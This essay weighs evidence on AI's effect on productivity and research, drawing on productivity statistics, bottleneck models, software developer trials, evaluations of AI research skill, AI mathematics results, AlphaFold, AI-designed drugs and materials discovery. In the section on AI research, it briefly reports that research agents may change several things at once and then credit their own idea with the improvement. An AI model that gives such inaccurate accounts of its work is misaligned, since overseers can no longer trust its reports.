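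Even so, worse chips could have held AI back. Researchers popularised backpropagation, the method that still trains neural networks, in 1986. Its most famous early success, AlexNet, came in 2012, after the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about 13 more times. Other things had changed by then, including the supply of labelled pictures on the internet, but AlexNet would have been impractical on the computers of 1986. If chips had been a year behind throughout, AlexNet might well have appeared a year later. The pass-through can therefore be high over several decades even when AI and computing grow at very different rates within each decade.

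Some AI capabilities also kept improving during the winters, even as the field's reputation fell. In 1988, during the second winter, the chess computer Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament game. Harris cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware bring steady gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. Chess programs could keep improving as chips improved, while expert systems were failing for other reasons.

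The delay between better chips and better AI is probably much shorter now. AI companies buy new chips as soon as factories can make them, and they already have methods that work better with more computing power. So the AI winters aren't evidence that a slowdown in chip progress today would take decades to affect AI.

### Fast AI and slow productivity

After 2012, by contrast, AI improved quickly while the economies of rich countries grew slowly. The usual measure is labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which rises when technology improves but also when workers get more equipment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American labour productivity grew by 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, compared with 2.2% a year from 1947 to late 2026. At the higher rate, Americans would have produced about 9% more per hour by the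 end of 2019. Productivity grew even more slowly in most of western Europe.

One explanation is that people take a long time to learn to use a new technology well. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, repeats the economist Paul David's example of electricity. Manufacturers had built their factories around a large central engine that drove the machines through belts, and they had to redesign them to benefit fully from electric motors. Electrification did not speed up until after 1914–17, more than thirty years after the first commercial power stations. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Fortune, 2026). American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

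Productivity figures can also fall while companies prepare to use a technology. Suppose a firm of 100 people moves five of them from making its product to reorganising the work around AI. Its measured output falls by 5%, although the reorganisation may be a valuable investment. If output later rises to 10% above its original level, the measured increase from the low point is nearly 16%. Economists call this dip and recovery a productivity J-curve. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's blog, illustrates it for AI using work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson.

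In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, told Feng (2026) that there are companies in each part of the curve. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have seen no results yet. Most have not used it on any significant scale. Perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and are seeing large gains.

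Surveys also suggest that AI adoption is at an early stage. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a survey of executives, that adoption was "widespread but shallow" and that measured gains were smaller than executives believed.

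People can use delay to explain away almost any disappointing result. Electricity and computers did eventually raise productivity, but we remember them partly for that reason. The argument for delay would be more convincing if the industries that adopted AI first already accounted for most of the growth in productivity.

A simpler explanation is that AI used to affect very little of the economy. If AI doubles the productivity of work that makes up 2% of all costs, it saves 1% of the total. Spread over ten years, that adds only about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. This probably explains most of the gap from 2012 to 2022, when companies used AI mainly for tasks such as recommending videos, targeting advertisements and translating text. This explanation weakens as AI spreads to more kinds of work.

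### Research gets harder

Neither explanation accounts for why productivity growth slowed in the first place. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) dates the American slowdown to 2007, five years before AlexNet. The think tank favours the theory that growth comes in long waves, as people develop, spread and exhaust each general-purpose technology.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb offered another explanation in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divide the growth of a technology into two parts:

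growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put far more money and people into chip research. Harris cites an estimate by Bloom and his co-authors that the productivity of this research fell eighteen-fold over the period, so research effort had to grow by about 7% a year to keep chips improving at the same rate. Bloom and his co-authors found smaller falls in research on crops and medicine.

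Using patent abstracts, Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues found that sectors influenced each other more over the decades in which returns to research fell. They conclude that weakening links between sectors did not cause the fall.

The growing difficulty of research helps explain how AI could advance quickly while other technologies slowed. AI companies have enormously increased their spending on computing and staff, while most other fields have had no comparable increase. If how fast a field advances depends on how fast its research budget grows, governments and investors can speed up or slow down fields separately, even if research is getting harder at the same rate in all of them. But this explanation doesn't fit the timing perfectly, because research was already getting harder in the 1990s, when American productivity growth sped up.

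In the discussion below Harris's digest, Jaime Sevilla pointed out that standard growth models still predict accelerating growth if AI can do most useful work, because money can then buy more AI workers. Thorstad replied that most economists remain sceptical of such predictions. The fall in research productivity was measured with human researchers, whose numbers can't double every year, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if AI could replace them.

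### Productivity up to late 2026

American productivity, measured as output per hour, grew 2.3% a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In that last quarter it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

Some economists see the effect of AI in these numbers. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies reached the rising part of the J-curve. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had thought that individual workers' gains were not yet visible in national statistics, but changed that view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data.

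A single quarter is weak evidence. The bureau first estimated growth of 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026, and a month later new data raised that by 1.3 percentage points, far more than any effect AI could plausibly have had on the quarter. The growth is also uneven, since output per hour in manufacturing was slightly lower than a year earlier and has risen by only 0.3% a year since 2019.

The timing doesn't favour AI as the main cause either. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the improvement in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect has so far been small. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that productivity has tended to grow faster in industries that use more AI, but that a small group of industries accounts for most of the national gain, and differences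 in AI use explain little of that gain.

Furman told Feng in July that AI had perhaps added half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. By his figures productivity had grown by 2.1% a year, or about 14% in total, so AI would account for roughly one-thirtieth of the increase. The economist Ilian Mihov was more sceptical in the same article. He calculated that the gains in 2024 and 2025 had not come from total factor productivity, whose growth had since turned negative. His calculation is hard to reconcile with the official estimate of 0.8% growth in total factor productivity in 2025, and he spoke before the strong third quarter.

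AI has had a clearer effect on spending than on productivity. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts investment in data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP. He estimates, using the Federal Reserve's economic model, that this investment raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in the stock market brings the figure to 0.6%. These estimates cover extra demand but leave out any productivity gains. Furman thinks such gains have begun, but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

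Furman's figures provide some evidence on whether AI takes resources from other fields. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on new factories, adjusted for construction costs, fell by 22% in a year. Some of that decline would probably have happened anyway, because government subsidies had produced an unusual boom in chip and battery plants. But Furman also describes how AI spending can directly hold back other investment. The economy was already near full employment when the AI boom began, so the extra demand pushes up interest rates, which makes borrowing and building more expensive for everyone else.

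## Experiments and workplace studies of AI in research and development

National statistics can't separate AI's effect from everything else that changed at the same time. Within a company or laboratory, researchers can compare people who have AI with people who don't, or the same people before and after they start using it. Most of these studies measure particular tasks, such as writing code, so we also need to know how much a faster task speeds up a whole research project.

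### From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose a project takes ten months, with five for reading, programming and analysis, and five for growing cells. If AI did the first half instantly, the cells would still take five months, so the project would be at most twice as fast. If AI could instead do 80% of the work instantly, two months would remain and the project would be five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit on the speedup Amdahl's law.

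The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends the idea to a laboratory that can move money from one task to another. He treats research as a large number of tasks and supposes that

rate of progress ∝ (mean of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where r is the output of each task and θ is a negative number that sets how strong the bottlenecks are. Take two equally important tasks that each start with an output of 1, and let AI raise the output of one without limit. If θ is −1, the rate of progress doubles. If θ is −10, it rises by only 7%, because the slower task holds everything up.

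The laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks as well as it can. Jones proves that an advance in AI then multiplies the rate of progress by

[λ^(−b) × s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ)) / γ + ρ × (1 − s)]^(−1/b), where b = θ / (θ − 1)

Here γ is the share of tasks that machines already do, and s is the share of the budget spent on them. The advance makes machines λ times as productive and leaves people with a fraction ρ of the tasks they used to do.

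If λ is infinite, the first term disappears, leaving only ρ(1 − s) inside the brackets. This is the part of the old budget that paid for tasks people still have to do. When θ is extremely negative, b is 1, and the formula gives the same limits as the ten-month project: twice as fast if half the budget went on those tasks, and five times as fast if a fifth did. With θ at −1, the limits rise to 4 and 25 times as fast, because unlimited output from AI partly makes up for the scarcity of everything else. For example, scientists might learn more from each batch of cells if AI analysed it more thoroughly.

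Jones sets s at about a third, based on official figures for research spending. The table shows the maximum possible speedup in research for that value of s if machines were infinitely productive.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Limit if θ = −1 | Limit if θ is extremely negative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 3 times |
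| 80% | 56 times | 7.5 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 15 times |

Even these limits assume that every machine in the laboratory, including microscopes, becomes infinitely productive. If AI does half of the machines' tasks and none of the people's, infinitely productive AI speeds up progress by only 44% when θ is −1. So AI speeds up progress much more by doing a wide range of research tasks than by doing a few extremely well.

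The large difference between the two columns shows how much the result depends on θ, which nobody has measured well for AI. Jones's figure of −1 for a typical field comes from an earlier study of how much the results of all-human teams depend on their weaker and stronger members. He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much. The formula also gives only the immediate effect. If discoveries get harder to make as a field advances, some of the acceleration will fade.

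### Software developers

Researchers have measured AI's effects most often in software. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, although both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Recruiting for such experiments gets harder as AI becomes more useful, and some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without it. In a survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks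 that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

Another approach is to study a company where everyone is free to use AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests (batches of code changes sent for review) a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly met its target.

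AI may not have caused all of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimate that AI had raised output by 46% at the April 2026 level of use. The tools were not randomly assigned, however, and two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The researchers think those methods underestimate AI's effect because they treat the steep rise across the company in early 2026 as unrelated to it.

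The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But reviewing became a bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68% as the company turned to automated review. Developers did not have to reverse more changes than before, which is reassuring, but this doesn't show whether the extra code was worth writing.

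Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the effect of AI tools from lines of code to finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, and matched those who adopted the tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of related changes. They worked on 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are packaged versions with their own version numbers.

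Counting releases could understate the gain if each release now contains more improvements, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. Developers launched more new apps overall, but people did not spend more time with new apps, judging by ratings and downloads. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which might include some of the most valuable.

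To explain why the gains shrink at each stage, Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily AI's output can substitute for human effort at the next one. Their estimated elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to a θ of −3 in Jones's formula. At that value, infinitely productive machines would speed up the work by a factor of about 2.5 if half the budget still went on human tasks, compared with 4 when θ is −1. The two models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that bottlenecks in software are at least as strong as Jones assumed for research in general.

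### Research on AI itself

AI researchers have to decide which experiments to run as well as write code, and each experiment uses expensive computing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI makes these decisions in eight research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second AI, the same one in every attempt, writes and runs the code, so that the tested models' programming skill doesn't affect the comparison.

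Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, but could not use AI to choose or interpret their experiments. At least two experts attempted each task. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

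This result bears on Jones's bottlenecks. AI can't make a chip calculate faster, but if it chooses better experiments, researchers need fewer calculations to get the same result. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so the speed at which AI reaches good results has improved faster than the quality of the results it can reach.

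Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that could be scored quickly and reliably, usually in under ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts had worked with the scoring method available. Still, we would expect such a drop if AI depends heavily on clear feedback.

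The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models in the test, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes a similar fault, in which an agent may change the method, the data and a setting at once, then credit its own idea with the improvement.

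None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this may have more to do with the 40-hour tasks than with AI. The test also gave everyone a problem to solve, and choosing the problem may be the most valuable part of a researcher's judgement.

### Laboratories and product teams

Few randomised trials have tested AI in physical laboratories, and one of the largest involved novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to teach themselves a series of laboratory procedures. All could search the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. The three core procedures were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without.

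So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and there were some signs of one. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the margin of error runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because watching someone handle the equipment helps.

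The trial can't show whether trained scientists would benefit more from AI, because they would notice more of the mistakes, or less, because they need less advice.

The results look better when the work produces an idea or a document. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a trial by Dell'Acqua and his co-authors in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product development problems. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs working without it. However, according to a co-author's account, also called *The Cybernetic Teammate*, the trial took place in one-day workshops, and a good proposal written in a day still needs a lot of work to become a product that works and that people buy.

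In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger experiment, on 31,020 recent scientific papers across 150 fields. In 2024 they emailed AI-written comments on about half of the papers to their authors. Over the next month these authors posted 12.55% more revised versions than the others did. Few authors revise their papers in any given month, so the increase amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers. The other authors received no email, so a reminder of any kind might have had some of the same effect.

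In 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that an AI tool had greatly increased the number of new materials and patents produced by scientists at a large company. Economists and journalists cited the paper widely, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. That removed what had looked like the best evidence of a large effect on industrial scientists, though it doesn't show that AI is useless in materials research.

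Larger data sets don't solve the problem if scientists choose for themselves whether to use AI. Scimex's *AI tools help scientists' careers advance at the expense of scientific exploration* describes an analysis of over 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published three times as much as those who didn't. But ambitious scientists with large teams may adopt new tools sooner. The same analysis found that AI use narrows the range of subjects that scientists study, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). In that case, counting papers would exaggerate the benefit to science even if AI made each scientist more productive.

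### What short studies miss

Studies of single tasks can't capture how people use the time that AI saves. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was phrased. One reason is that people use AI to do things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might use it to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week. A trial that timed this task would measure a very large gain, even though the display might barely improve the research.

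Even the lower figures may be too high. In the early 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. In the survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about that result.

A short study can also miss benefits that take time to appear. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, and most of the estimated gain came with continued use. But a study of only the developers would have missed the extra work for reviewers.

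Longer trials are under way. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (2026), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes one that began in February 2026 and runs until June 2028. The trial gives some PhD students and young economists a specialised AI tool, and will measure the quality of their research as well as how many papers they submit. This would be much better evidence than a count of revisions. But at the current rate, METR's time horizon would grow about thirteenfold over the trial's 24 months, so the results may describe tools that hardly anyone still uses.

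### Whether AI research gains more than other research

AI seems likely to speed up AI research more than most other research, because ideas in AI are quick and cheap to test. A researcher can try a new training method on a small model in a few hours, discard it if the score is worse and try another. An AI agent can do the same without waiting for anyone, so even an agent with mostly bad ideas can make progress if it tests enough of them. AI companies can also train their models on automatically scored tasks, which makes the models better at this kind of work in particular.

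*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that a programmer can check a program by running tests, but in much of science the only real test is a physical experiment. If AI produces explanations faster than scientists can run those experiments, they may end up with more papers that sound plausible without learning much more.

Invented numbers show how large the gap could be. Suppose an AI lab spends 60% of its research budget on computing and 40% on staff, and needs the two in fixed proportions. If AI did all the staff's work for free, the same budget would buy 1.67 times as much research. If AI also used the computing 2.3 times as efficiently, as Opus 5.5 did in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the budget would buy 3.8 times as much. Now suppose a drug company spends 60% of its budget on clinical trials and the rest on staff. Free staff work would again buy 1.67 times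 as much research. AI could do better only by choosing more promising drugs to test, and the company would not know for years whether it had.

The studies so far don't prove that this gap exists, because none of them compares AI researchers with other scientists using the same models. The biology trial used models from mid-2025, when AI was also far worse than experts at AI research. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out that November, was 14% as efficient as the experts on the four tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn used to study hidden scoring. Some of the apparent difference between biology and AI research may therefore come from models improving between 2025 and 2026.

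Fast feedback is also not enough by itself. Programmers have it, but releases rose by only 30% because people still have to review the code and decide what to publish. AI research has a similar limit, since companies still have to pay for large training runs to find out which methods work at scale.

Other fields can also become easier for AI to work in. In *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025), Zeng, Wang and Sun studied Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2022 and found that those with strong AI capabilities gained more in fields where inventors had already combined AI with the field's own technology. These fields became readier for AI mainly through academic research. For example, scattered and inaccessible data held back early efforts to use AI in drug discovery, and AI worked better there once biologists had built large databases.

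Until other fields catch up, AI could advance much faster than the technologies it is supposed to improve. A slowdown aimed at AI would then hold those fields back less than the pace of AI progress suggests, because they are not yet getting the full benefit of existing models. But the effect would grow as scientists found faster ways to test ideas generated by AI, and it could already be large in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

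## How far AI has changed mathematics, biology, medicine and materials

AI has changed mathematics faster than biology, medicine or materials science, because a mathematician needs no laboratory to test an idea and a computer can often check the answer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 open problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. For an earlier batch of ten results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all the solutions at roughly $2,000.

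Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mathematicians can catch such errors by translating a proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of its proofs.

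On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a particular function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers occur. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

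Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that two programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis rather than a similar statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

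A Lean check covers only what is written in Lean. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so no computer had checked the written proof.

AI now gives mathematicians answers faster than they can learn from them. David Harvey co-invented the previous fastest method for multiplying very large integers, so he was among the people best placed to follow OpenAI's improvement on it. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) describes giving up on the paper and asking Claude to explain it. After two weeks of hard work he understood only a small fraction, while Claude seemed to take in the whole paper in a few minutes. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called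 its October maths release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

People still contributed a good deal to the hardest result. Alpöge, an expert in the subject, spent months guiding Claude towards it, whereas most of the October results came from a single prompt.

### Whether the new algorithms are useful

A Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Since 1965 computers have done this with the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log n operations for n samples. In November OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no method can use substantially fewer. The theorem counts only one kind of operation, adding two numbers after multiplying each by a weight.

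Maier (2026) writes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that "for practice, very little changes". When n is a million, log n is roughly 20 and √(log n) roughly 4.5, so the best conceivable program would be only four or five times as fast. Real programs also spend most of their time moving data in and out of memory, which the theorem does not count. Maier expects MRI scanners and audio software to keep the old method. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, had already described OpenAI's smaller October improvement as faster only in "some VERY theoretical sense".

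The new way to multiply integers is even further from use. A computer can multiply two long numbers by applying a Fourier transform to the digits of each, multiplying the results point by point, reversing the transform and carrying. OpenAI's model rearranged the transform into many small ones, which a computer can process together in slightly fewer steps than separately. For n-bit numbers, this reduces the work by a factor of (log n)^ε, where ε was 2^−182 in the first version. When n is a billion billion, that saves less than one part in 10^54.

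Harvey nevertheless considers the advance enormous. Experts believed that n log n was the limit, and for large enough numbers, a speedup by any fixed power of log n, however small, exceeds all the improvements made since 1971.

Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it beats the alternatives only on problems too large to arise in practice. In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) gives an extreme example from OpenAI's work on satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. The new algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 10^(10^25) variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the universe.

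Matrix multiplication matters more here, because training a neural network consists largely of multiplying grids of numbers. The school method for multiplying two n × n grids takes about n³ operations. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that OpenAI proved in November that the best possible exponent is 9/4, when many experts had been confident that it was 2. If n is 10,000, n³ is a trillion and n^(9/4) is a billion.

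But the exponent leaves out a constant factor. A method that takes C × n^(9/4) operations beats the school method only if C is less than n^(3/4), which is 1,000 for grids of this size. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik (2026) thinks most of AI's recent algorithms have constants too large for them to be useful at any practical size. A practical version would speed up AI itself, but we can't count on finding one.

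A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has little immediate use for a different reason, which is that programmers already manage without one. Encryption software needs large prime numbers. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a quick test for them that is certain to be right if a generalised form of the hypothesis holds, the form Alpöge set out to prove. Programmers instead use a randomised version of the test that wrongly passes a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. Repeating it 64 times makes a mistake practically impossible.

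Codebreaking is the most likely exception. Vitalik mentions a new quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind some of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and a rumoured attack on elliptic curves, which protect much internet traffic and most cryptocurrencies. The best general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, the square root of 2^256. If the rumour means that an attack now needs only the cube root, it would take about 2^85 steps, roughly seven trillion times fewer. That would still be extremely expensive, but a government might be able to afford it.

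An attack also doesn't need a factory, customers or regulatory approval. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that new AI capabilities usually affect the economy slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise work around them, but that attackers can skip those steps. Mathematical advances made with AI may therefore force companies to replace their encryption well before anyone builds something useful with those advances.

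### Protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, and its shape largely determines what it does. Biologists could spend months or years measuring a single shape. AlphaFold, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, learned from the shapes they had already measured. In a blind contest in 2020, it predicted many new shapes about as accurately as an experiment could. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published more than 200 million predictions, compared with roughly 200,000 shapes that biologists had measured in half a century. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

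Biologists seem to be measuring more protein shapes now that AlphaFold can predict them, which suggests that predictions are not a full substitute for experiments. In 2025 DeepMind cited an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, in which researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. One likely reason is that an X-ray experiment yields a pattern that is hard to interpret without a good first guess at the shape, which AlphaFold supplies. Patents and clinical papers also cited work that built on AlphaFold more often than they cited other structural biology.

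This is better evidence than a count of predictions, but it may only reflect that the most active laboratories adopted AlphaFold first. Much work also remains between a patent citation and a treatment.

Experiments remain necessary partly because predictions can be wrong. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's output with X-ray data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023), and found errors even in some parts predicted with very high confidence. Even a correct shape leaves much about a protein unexplained. In 2024 a team led from Vienna used AlphaFold to look for sperm proteins that might fit together, and identified one called Tmem81. To find out whether the protein mattered, the team had to breed fish and mice without it, and the males were infertile.

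Jones lists the steps needed to develop a cancer drug, one of which is predicting a protein's shape. Researchers also have to identify the mutation that drives the cancer, learn what the protein does and how the cell modifies it, and find a compound that blocks it without serious side effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold makes predicting the shape much cheaper and helps with a few of the other steps.

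### AI-designed drugs

The best-known test of an AI-designed drug is that of rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. It says that going from choosing the protein to having a candidate ready for safety studies took about 18 months.

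*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025) reports a 12-week trial in 71 patients. The 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. This is encouraging, because patients with this disease normally get steadily worse. But the margins of error overlap, the trial mainly tested safety, and twelve weeks is too short to show whether anyone lives longer.

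Early results in a drug trial may not last. Recursion, another AI drug company, used automated image analysis to identify an existing compound as a possible treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. After a year of treatment, scans of patients on the higher dose looked promising. The improvement did not last with longer follow-up, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has got further. In December 2025 Takeda, which owns the drug, reported that it had worked better than both a placebo and an existing pill in large phase 3 trials, the last stage before a company applies for approval. The drug's designers relied heavily on simulations of molecular physics as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI success depends on the definition.

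Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues collected the early trial results in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules (88%) succeeded. In phase 2, which looks for signs that a drug works, 4 of 10 (40%) did. According to the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, the rates for all drugs in the 2010s were 52% and 29%. If AI-discovered drugs kept succeeding at their early rates in these two phases and matched other drugs after that, about 18% of those entering trials would reach the market, compared with 8% of all drugs.

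That would more than double the number of new drugs from the same number of trials. However, 4 successes out of 10 is consistent with a true rate from 12% to 74%. The improvement in phase 1 is better established, but phase 1 mainly tests safety, and a safe molecule may still not work as a treatment.

Faster design shortens drug development only modestly. The same industry group found that drugs took 10.5 years on average from the first human trial to approval. If a company needs four years to get a candidate into trials and AI cuts this to 18 months, the total falls from 14.5 years to 12, a saving of 17%. AI can help companies recruit suitable patients and handle the paperwork, but testing whether a drug works for two years still requires treating people for two years.

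### New materials

In 2023 Merchant and colleagues at DeepMind published GNoME, a program that predicts which crystals would be stable. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known materials. GNoME proposed 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 381,000 were still stable when the new crystals were also compared with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, a tiny share, but nobody had tried to make most of the rest.

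The calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero and a perfectly regular arrangement of atoms, and it does not show how to make the crystal. In the same year, the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the lab's data in 2024 and concluded that it had made no new materials. Many of the supposed discoveries seemed to be known compounds in which atoms of different elements share the same positions at random, which the predictions did not account for.

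Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists, also reviewed GNoME's list in 2024 and found little sign of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They pointed out that many were minor variations on known materials or contained rare radioactive elements.

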